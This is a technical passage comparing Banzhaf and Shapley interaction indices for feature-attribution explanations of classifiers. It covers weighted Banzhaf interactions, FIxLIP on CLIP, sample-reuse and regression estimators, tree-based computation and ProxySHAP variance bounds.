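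Masking shifts a model's predictions towards particular classes, and Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that this shift depends strongly on the share of the input that is missing. In one test, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters answered medical exam questions with up to 90 percent of the words replaced by a placeholder. They measured the shift by comparing how often a model chose each class on intact and on masked inputs. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because even an ideal classifier would always choose the most common class if it could see no words.

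If the shift depended only on how many words were missing, it would add the same amount to every word's score and another fixed amount to every pair's score. The rankings would stay the same, but the signs could change. If the shift also grew by the same amount with each missing word, it would cancel out of the pair scores. In practice it probably also depends on which words are missing, in which case the rankings can change too.

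Two methods can reduce these distortions without changing the index. Sridhar and colleagues fit a simple correction to the model's outputs, preferably a separate one for each level of masking. This improved LIME and SHAP explanations in their test on brain scans, but they did not report the same test for text. Hase and colleagues trained the classifier on both masked and intact texts. On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. This works well for someone building a classifier, but it doesn't help explain one already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier.

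### Choosing the keeping probability

The remaining option is to change which masked texts count. For a group S of s words in a text of n words, the weighted Banzhaf interaction at keeping probability p is

Σ pᵗ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻ᵗ × (discrete derivative of S at T),

where the sum runs over all kept sets T of the other words, and t is the number of words in T. It is the expected discrete derivative when each of the other words stays visible with probability p, independently of the rest. For a pair, this is the D(p) of the earlier sections. In Möbius coefficients, it is

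Σ a(T) × p^(|T|−|S|),

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain S.

Setting p to 1/2 gives the ordinary Banzhaf interaction index. At p = 0, the index equals the Möbius coefficient of S. At p = 1, every other word is kept, so the score of a single word is its leave-one-out score. At p = 0.9, a word in a 101-word review appears with 84 to 96 of the other 100 words about 97 percent of the time.

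In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Jean-Luc Marichal and Pierre Mathonet derive these interactions from a best fit, as Hammer and Holzman had done for p = 1/2. They weight the error on each masked text by the probability of drawing that text. The scores of the largest groups in the fit are those groups' weighted Banzhaf interactions. Each word can also have its own probability of being kept, but the index then doesn't treat all words alike.

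The spam filters with four suspicious words show how much p can matter. If any two of the words trigger the filter, the derivative of +1 for "free" and "cash", with neither other word visible, has probability (1−p)². The derivative of −1, with exactly one other word visible, has probability 2p(1−p). The pair score is therefore

(1−p)² − 2p(1−p) = (1−p)(1−3p).

This is positive below p = 1/3 and negative between 1/3 and 1. For the filter that needs three of the four words, the same reasoning gives p(2−3p), which is positive below p = 2/3.

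| Keeping probability | Pair score, two words needed | Pair score, three words needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.63 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Average over all p | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted Banzhaf index gives the two filters opposite signs only for p between 1/3 and 2/3. The ordinary Banzhaf index uses p = 1/2, so this apparent advantage over the Shapley index depends on the choice of p. For an analyst studying a message that contains all four words, the scores near p = 1 are more relevant. At those values, the three-word filter has the more strongly negative interaction, because the message is still flagged if it loses either "free" or "cash", but not if it loses both.

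### The Shapley index as an average over p

The last row of the table contains the Shapley interaction scores. The link between the two indices described earlier for pairs holds for groups of any size:

Shapley interaction index of S = average of the weighted Banzhaf interaction of S as p runs from 0 to 1.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, give a short proof. Let m = n − s be the number of other words. At a given p, a kept set of t words has the weight pᵗ(1−p)ᵐ⁻ᵗ. By a standard integral, the average of this weight over all p is

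t!(m−t)!/(m+1)!,

which is exactly the weight in the Shapley interaction index.

The random orders behind the Shapley value give a more intuitive derivation. Suppose each other word, and the group S as a single block, arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If S arrives at time p, each other word has already arrived with probability p, so averaging over the arrival time of S means averaging over p. The arrival times also put the words and the block in a random order, which is how the Shapley index draws its kept sets.

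The Banzhaf index is therefore the curve's height at the midpoint, and the Shapley index is its average height. For the two-word filter, the curve is above zero for the first third of the range and below zero for the rest, and the two areas cancel, so the Shapley score is zero.

Marichal and Mathonet connect this to what the analyst knows about p. If all words share one keeping probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the average of the weighted Banzhaf index over p is the Shapley index. If each word has its own unknown probability, independent of the others, the average is the Banzhaf index. Each word is then visible half the time, regardless of which other words are visible. When the probability is shared, seeing many words makes a high p more likely, so the next word is more likely to be visible.

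Calculating the whole curve doesn't always require more classifier runs. Marichal and Mathonet show that the interactions of all orders at one value of p determine those at every other value. An analyst could therefore calculate the curve for "not" and "bad" from a SPEX surrogate. But SPEX fits its surrogate to texts with half the words missing, so the values near p = 1 would be extrapolations and might be inaccurate.

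Wettenstein and colleagues use the identity to compute Shapley interactions for models made of decision trees. They calculate the weighted Banzhaf interaction at eight fixed values of p and take a weighted average, which was accurate to machine precision in their tests. On a CPU, their method computed pair interactions about 4 to 58 times faster than the standard one. It could also speed up computing Shapley interactions from boosted trees fitted to a text classifier, such as those in ProxySPEX, but the classifier itself would still have to run just as many times.

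### FIxLIP: weighted Banzhaf interactions for images and captions

The main test of weighted Banzhaf interactions used models that compare images with text. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIxLIP, a method for models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. FIxLIP divides the image into square patches and the caption into tokens, then masks some of each, setting patches to zero and hiding tokens with the attention mask. The value function is the similarity score for the patches and tokens that remain.

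FIxLIP then fits a constant, a score for each patch and token, and a score for each pair, weighting each masked input according to p. At p = 1/2, this is Faith-Banzhaf. A token's weighted Banzhaf value is its own score plus p times the sum of its pair scores, and these values are useful for making a simple heat map. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch showing the word "dollar", so CLIP had matched the image to the caption partly for the wrong reason.

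Baniecki and colleagues prefer weighted Banzhaf interactions to Shapley interactions mainly because a higher p gives more weight to inputs that resemble real ones. When most of an image and caption is missing, the image becomes unrecognisable and the caption ambiguous.

The other reason is computation. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. With a fixed p, the masks for the image and the caption are independent, so FIxLIP can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions and combine them into a million similarity scores. Baniecki and colleagues write that it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split this way. For the Shapley interaction index, the integral shows that they can't, because a single shared p controls how much of both the image and the caption is visible. The integral also suggests a workaround that Baniecki and colleagues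 did not try, which is to run the fast method at several values of p and average the pair scores.

They tested p at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and advise a higher p where unnatural inputs are a concern. Explanations fitted at 0.7 predicted the similarity of inputs masked at 0.3 much better than explanations fitted at 0.3 predicted that of inputs masked at 0.7, so 0.7 is the safer of the two if the explanation has to work at both levels. This doesn't establish that 0.7 is the best value, and they did not test higher values.

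In another experiment, they used 1,000 images with captions and removed the parts that each explanation marked as important. Explanations with p = 0.7 did better when up to half of the input was missing, and those with p = 0.3 did better when more was missing. Each setting also gave the most accurate predictions for inputs masked at its own p, as it was fitted to do. Shapley interactions did well on average across masking levels.

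A "pointing game" gives a comparison that doesn't favor any p by design. Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one image, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and used captions that named one to four of them. The word "cat" should have positive interactions with the patches that show the cat and negative ones with the rest. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the expected sign. These are the results for two versions of CLIP, one with 49 patches per image and one with 196:

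| Method | 49 patches, one object | 49 patches, four objects | 196 patches, one object | 196 patches, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
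| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The advantage of pairs over single scores is clear, especially with four objects. The choice of weights matters much less, and no version is best for both models. Shapley interactions match or slightly beat every Banzhaf version with 49 patches, and p = 0.5 is best with 196. The recommended higher p therefore brings no consistent benefit here. (exCLIP, a method that scores only pairs of one word and one patch, beat them all when the caption named several objects.)

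Baniecki and colleagues also gave the Shapley version less data, about 131,000 similarity scores per explanation compared with about 2.1 million for the Banzhaf versions, because these took roughly the same time to compute. The fast method reduced the time spent running the model more than 20-fold and the total time about fivefold. Changing p requires no extra computation. FIxLIP is still slow compared with simpler methods that score only single patches or tokens, which take about a second. With 196 patches and 30 tokens there are 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues scored only the pairs among the 72 most important pieces, or only those that link a word to a patch.

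This evidence comes from image–text encoders, not text classifiers. Most of the masked pieces were image patches, and removing one usually leaves a picture recognisable, whereas removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A classifier such as BERT also reads all the words together, so the method that made FIxLIP fast would not work for it. The argument for a higher p still applies to text, but it is unknown how much a higher p would improve explanations of a sentiment classifier.

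### Whether p is one choice too many

One objection to weighted Banzhaf interactions is that the analyst must also justify the choice of p, and could choose it to get a preferred result. In the two-word spam filter, "free" and "cash" reinforce each other slightly at p = 0.3 but are substitutes at p = 0.7.

The axioms are of little help in choosing p. Any p other than 1/2 violates 2-efficiency without making single-word scores efficient. For example, if two words have an effect of 1 only when both are visible, each has a value of p. Their values sum to 2p, but the two words merged into one unit have a value of 1, so the totals match only when p = 1/2.

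The usual reply is that using the Shapley index also involves a choice, because it gives values of p from 0 to 0.1, where almost none of the text remains, as much weight as values from 0.9 to 1. Efficiency is a reason to accept this equal weighting for single words but not for pairs, because the Shapley interaction index is not efficient. Marichal and Mathonet hold that no index suits every practical situation and that the choice often depends on the problem.

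The reply is right, but averaging over p is still useful, because any single p can give important words scores near zero. For the Dickens classifier, each word has a value of p⁹, which rises from 0.002 at p = 0.5 to 0.39 at p = 0.9, so a higher p corrects the low scores that the ordinary Banzhaf value gives these words. But in the review with ten redundant words of praise, each word has a value of (1−p)⁹, which falls from 0.002 to one billionth over the same range. The Shapley value is 0.1 in both cases. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of classifier this is has good reason to average, or to calculate the scores at several values of p.

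A single p is easier to defend if the analyst chooses it before seeing any scores and to fit a specific question. Someone who wants to know how a review's classification would change if a tenth of its words were missing should use p = 0.9. If the score of "not bad" is positive at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the choice of p has little effect on the conclusion that the two words reinforce each other. If the sign changes, as it does for the spam filters, the analyst should report the scores at several values of p, because the Banzhaf or Shapley score alone would not show the change.

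## How accurately each score can be estimated from a limited number of model calls

An exact Shapley or Banzhaf score generally requires the classifier's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-word text. A 200-word review has more than 10⁶⁰ of them. Scores for texts of this length are therefore estimates from a few hundred or a few thousand classifier runs, and their error depends on the index and the estimation method.

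### Reusing every run for every word

A simple way to estimate a word's Banzhaf value is to mask each of the other words with probability 1/2, run the classifier with the word visible and again with it masked, and average the difference in output over many repetitions. Each pair of runs is used for only one word, so a 200-word review needs a separate set of runs for each of its 200 words.

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) introduced maximum sample reuse, which uses every run of the classifier to estimate every word's score. Each run masks every word independently with probability 1/2. The score of word i is the average output when i is visible minus the average output when it is masked. With 1,000 runs, each word is visible in about 500 and masked in the rest. This works because the other words are visible half the time whether or not i is.

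The same runs give the pair scores. For "not" and "bad", the analyst sorts the runs into four groups (both visible, only "not", only "bad", neither), averages the output over each group, and combines the four averages into a discrete derivative. Each average uses a quarter of the runs. In general, an interaction of order k combines 2ᵏ averages, each from a 1/2ᵏ share of the runs. The variance of the estimate is therefore about 4ᵏ times the variance of the output, divided by the number of runs, so a pair score has about twice the standard error of a word score.

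Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value is the only rule satisfying linearity, symmetry and dummy that is a difference of two plain averages like this. If masks were drawn with every number of visible words equally likely, as suits the Shapley value, word i would tend to be visible when more of the other words were too. The difference between the two averages would then include effects of those other words.

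Weights can correct for this. The general formula that Thies and colleagues use gives each output a weight of (n+1)/t if word i is among the t visible words, and −(n+1)/(n−t) if it is masked. The average of the weighted outputs over all runs then estimates the Shapley value of i, and every run again contributes to the estimate for every word. Wang and Jia had rejected a weighted version as numerically unstable, but they combined it with coin-toss masks, which almost never produce the nearly empty and nearly full texts that the Shapley value needs. With suitable masks, the loss of accuracy is modest. For a 100-word text, the variance is at most 10.5 for a Shapley value and 4 for a Banzhaf value, in units of the largest squared output divided by the number of runs.

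### Stable rankings under noise

Wang and Jia measured how much each training example is worth to a model, so their players are training examples rather than words, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Because training involves randomness, two models trained on the same examples can differ in accuracy. They scored 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five repetitions that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out scores.

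Their theorem concerns the safety margin. Suppose example i beats example j by at least τ on average, at every size of the set that either could join. The safety margin is the smallest change in the outputs that could undo this ranking, measured as the Euclidean distance over all 2ⁿ outputs. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all the rules in its class, τ × 2^(n/2−1). It weights all outputs equally, so an adversary can't do more damage by targeting the outputs with the largest weights. For n = 20, its margin is 512τ, compared with about 13τ for the Shapley value and τ for leave-one-out.

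The guarantee is for the worst case, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, and real noise is rarely adversarial. The theorem also assumes that i scores higher than j at every size, so without noise any average over sizes ranks i first. It therefore covers only pairs that the Shapley and Banzhaf values already rank in the same order, and it gives no basis for choosing between the two values when they disagree.

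The Banzhaf value's robustness to noise is less useful for text, since a trained sentiment classifier normally returns the same output each time it receives the same masked text. Noise does matter when the output is an estimate, such as when an analyst samples a language model's answers several times or fills the masked positions with random words. Even for training data, more stable rankings did not always lead to better decisions. In a test of finding mislabelled examples, Banzhaf values beat Shapley values on eight of 13 datasets, tied on one and lost on four.

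### Why sample reuse can do badly

According to Wang and Jia's bounds, reuse needs fewer runs than scoring one word at a time by a factor of n. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on eight tabular datasets. They allowed 20 runs per feature and measured the squared error of the Banzhaf values relative to the squared size of the true values. These are the median errors on four of the datasets:

| Features | One at a time | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
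|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Reuse came last on all eight, probably because it changes all the features at once, so the effects of the other features add noise to each score. In a purely additive model, scoring one feature at a time gives the exact answer from two runs, because the feature always adds the same amount. Reuse still has a relative squared error of about n divided by the number of runs, which is 0.05 here. The measured errors are close to this, which suggests that interactions added little noise in these models.

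When words interact strongly, reusing each model run to score every word can be more accurate than scoring one word at a time. In "not bad, not boring", adding "bad" changes the output by anything from −1 to 2, so scoring one word at a time is noisy too. In this example, reuse has about a third of the variance for the same number of runs. Reuse also did better in Wang and Jia's own comparison, which used ten training examples.

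Kernel Banzhaf, the third method in the table, fits one score per feature to the sampled outputs by least squares. The fit accounts for the other features' separate effects, so these no longer count as noise. The method also runs each mask together with its opposite, which hides the visible words and shows the masked ones. As with the flipped words in SPEX, only Fourier terms for odd-sized groups change sign, so the terms for pairs and groups of four cancel when one output is subtracted from the other. In "not bad, not boring", pairs and groups of four account for 68 percent of the variance. The only remaining noise comes from the three-word groups, which account for less than 2 percent.

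KernelSHAP already estimated Shapley values by regression, and later versions pair each mask with its opposite. Liu and colleagues brought estimation of the Banzhaf value up to the same standard, so their work does not give it an advantage over the Shapley value.

### Exact scores for decision trees

For some models, such as decision trees, an algorithm can use the model's structure to compute exact scores without running every masked input. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared the two values on decision trees. The algorithm keeps a separate subtotal for each possible number of visible features when computing Shapley values, but needs only a single total for Banzhaf values. This reduces the computation by a factor equal to the depth of the tree. On a deep tree that predicts flight delays, Banzhaf values took 14 minutes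 and Shapley values took more than five hours. On the smallest model, there was no difference in running time.

Karczmarz and colleagues conclude that both values deliver essentially the same explanations. They counted how many swaps it takes to turn the Shapley ranking of the top ten features into the Banzhaf ranking:

| Data | Boosted trees | One deep tree |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 1.05 | 1.73 |
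| Health survey | 0.34 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.73 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 3.08 | 6.39 |

Two random orders of the same ten features are about seven swaps apart, so it is fair to call the Banzhaf and Shapley rankings "essentially the same" for most of the boosted trees but not for the larger single trees. Karczmarz and colleagues suspect that rounding errors in the Shapley calculations cause the differences. On an artificial tree of depth 50, these errors were large enough to make the Shapley results meaningless, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Two implementations of the Shapley value also disagreed markedly on the health-insurance tree. But a deep tree can also contain interactions among many features, and the two methods divide the credit for those interactions differently. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rounding errors and how much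 from these interactions.

They also prove that a feature's average absolute score is the same under any weighting, including these two, if every combination of yes-or-no features is equally common in the data and each feature always moves the output in the same direction. Texts meet neither condition, because some word combinations are much more common than others, and "bad" lowers the output in one context and raises it in another.

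The Banzhaf value's speed and stability on trees have since become much less important. Wettenstein and colleagues compute single-feature Shapley values by averaging weighted Banzhaf scores at eight probabilities of keeping a feature. On a CPU, their method was up to 10.6 times faster than the standard algorithm and had smaller rounding errors. The developers of XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, have adopted their CPU code. The Shapley value now requires eight evaluations, compared with one for the Banzhaf value, whatever the depth of the tree.

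### How ProxySHAP combines trees with sampling

Boosted trees can approximate BERT's outputs on the masked versions of one text, as in ProxySPEX. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP adds a step that estimates the error in the trees' approximation.

The first step is to fit the trees to the classifier's outputs on a sample of masked texts. The exact scores of the trees then come from their leaves. An input reaches a leaf only if certain words are visible and certain others are masked. Suppose these conditions involve all the words in a group S and k further words, a of which must be visible. The leaf then contributes its predicted value to the score of S, with a minus sign if it requires an odd number of the words in S to be masked, divided by

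- 2ᵏ for the Banzhaf index, or
- (k+1) × C(k, a) for the Shapley index.

Leaves that don't involve all of S contribute nothing. The reciprocal of each of these numbers is the probability that the further words meet the leaf's conditions when a coin toss decides whether to include each word (Banzhaf) or when words are added in random order (Shapley). Computing either index takes one pass over the leaves. In Thies and colleagues' tests, this was usually faster than ProxySPEX's method, which uses Fourier coefficients, and sometimes more than 10,000 times faster.

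In the second step, ProxySHAP subtracts the trees' predictions from the classifier's outputs on the same masked texts. It estimates the interactions in these residuals with weighted sample reuse and adds the estimates to the trees' scores. Because the scores are linear, the two parts add up to the classifier's scores. If the sample included every masked text, the result would be exact, whereas the trees' scores alone could still be wrong.

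### How noisy the correction is

The correction removes the trees' error but adds sampling noise. Thies and colleagues bound the variance of weighted sample reuse when every number of visible words is equally likely. For Shapley interactions of order k, the bound grows as nᵏ⁻¹ when k ≥ 2, but only as log n for single words (k = 1). For Banzhaf interactions, it grows as 4ᵏ√n. Each bound is also proportional to the largest squared output and inversely proportional to the number of runs.

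For pairs, the comparison is thus between n and 16√n, and Thies and colleagues infer from these leading terms that the Banzhaf index gains an advantage only above 256 words. But the leading terms leave out constant factors. The exact expressions in their proofs give these values for pairs, in the same units as before:

| Words | Shapley | Banzhaf, same masks | Banzhaf, coin-toss masks |
|---|---|---|---|
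| 14 | 45 | 36 | 16 |
| 30 | 79 | 51 | 16 |
| 100 | 223 | 91 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2,032 | 286 | 16 |

The Banzhaf bound is lower than the Shapley bound for texts of four or more words, and with coin-toss masks it stays at 16 however long the text is. The Shapley bound can also be brought down to 16, but only for one pair of words at a time, by drawing masks to match that pair's weights. Coin-toss masks match the Banzhaf weights of every pair at once.

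The worst case for the Shapley bound is a classifier that returns 1 for every masked text. It has no interactions, but the positive and negative weights don't cancel exactly in a random sample. Subtracting a constant from the outputs would solve this, and fitting the trees first does roughly that. The bounds therefore show how the noise can grow, but the actual error may be much smaller. They also assume masks independent of the trees, while ProxySHAP uses the same masks for both steps because this worked better in practice.

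The experiments on 32 tabular datasets did not follow the order of the bounds. With 35,000 runs, the correction improved Shapley pair scores for datasets with up to about 90 features, but it stopped improving Banzhaf pair scores at about 35 features. The trees may have already estimated the Banzhaf scores well, leaving little to correct. The choice of masks probably also contributed, because Thies and colleagues made every number of visible features equally likely for both indices, which suits the Shapley weights better than the Banzhaf weights. They found no clear difference between two ways of drawing masks, but they compared them only on Shapley pairs and did not test masks drawn by coin toss.

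They advise using the correction when there are fewer than about 30 features, or when the number of runs is far larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples, the correction already made the scores worse in datasets with more than 30 features.

### Results on 54 datasets

The full benchmark has 46 tabular datasets, five image datasets, two molecule datasets and one text dataset. Thies and colleagues explained 30 inputs from each and compared ProxySHAP with five other estimators, including ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the regression method of Fumagalli and colleagues. For Banzhaf pairs and triples, ProxySHAP with boosted trees had the lowest error on almost all datasets, for almost any number of runs. A simpler version, which replaces the trees with a regression on words and pairs, sometimes did better on pairs. The results for Shapley interactions were similar, except that KernelSHAP-IQ could have the lowest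 error on pairs when there were about 30 features and many runs.

The text dataset, IMDB reviews classified by DistilBERT, is not among the exceptions that Thies and colleagues name for either index. However, each review has only 14 parts to mask, which gives 16,384 masked versions. That is few enough to compute the true scores and measure the error, but it makes estimates unnecessary. This dataset is also the easy case for the correction.

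The evidence for ProxySHAP on long inputs comes mostly from models that suit it. For every tabular dataset with more than 25 features, including three with over 1,000, the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which ProxySHAP's own boosted trees can imitate easily. Thies and colleagues point out this possible bias and note that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model. CLIP is the closest of these to a long text, with 60 to 72 image patches and caption tokens per input. With the same number of model runs, ProxySHAP's Faith-Banzhaf estimates identified influential parts of CLIP's input better than those from FIxLIP's original regression or from ProxySPEX. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower and brought no improvement.

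An analyst would probably use the trees alone for a long review. With few runs and many features, about 2,000 shallow trees worked better than the default 100 deeper trees.

### Whether Banzhaf scores are still cheaper

The Banzhaf index has a clear advantage when an analyst samples without fitting a model, particularly for pairs and larger groups, because one set of masks, each made by keeping or removing every word on a coin toss, can be used to estimate every score. The advantage becomes small when the scores are computed mainly from fitted trees or a regression. Both indices can be computed from the same trees with nearly the same amount of computation, and they share the classifier runs, which are usually the slowest step. The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of index, as with the Faith-Shap timings.

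The remaining choice is which masked texts to run. If a coin toss decides whether each word of a long review is masked, almost all the masked texts will have about half their words visible. Shapley scores from trees fitted to those texts would therefore be partly extrapolation, as with a SPEX surrogate. Making every number of visible words equally likely covers both indices, but most of the runs then go to texts that hardly affect the Banzhaf scores. An analyst who wants to report both indices can accept that inefficiency.

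A score with a low estimation error also isn't necessarily the right one to estimate. Suppose an analyst is limited to 1,000 random masks for the Dickens classifier, which needs all ten words. If a coin toss decides whether each word is visible, there is a 38 percent chance that none of the masks shows the full quotation, and sample reuse then gives every word a Banzhaf score of zero. The true score is 0.002, and the standard error is also about 0.002. For the Shapley value, every number of visible words is equally likely, so about 91 of the 1,000 masks show the full quotation. The true score is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. The Banzhaf estimate has one fifth of the Shapley estimate's standard error, but it can't reliably distinguish the words of the quotation from words that do nothing.

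In less extreme cases, sampling error can hide the difference between the indices. The pair "not bad" in "not bad, not boring" has a Shapley score of 2.6 and a Banzhaf score of 2.7. If the output on a longer text varied as much as it does in this example, a Banzhaf pair score estimated from 1,000 coin-toss masks with plain sample reuse would have a standard error of about 0.15. An analyst can check for sampling error by repeating the estimate with new masks. If the scores change by more than the difference between the indices, more runs or a better estimator will improve the explanation more than switching indices. Otherwise, the difference comes from the weights, and more runs won't remove it.
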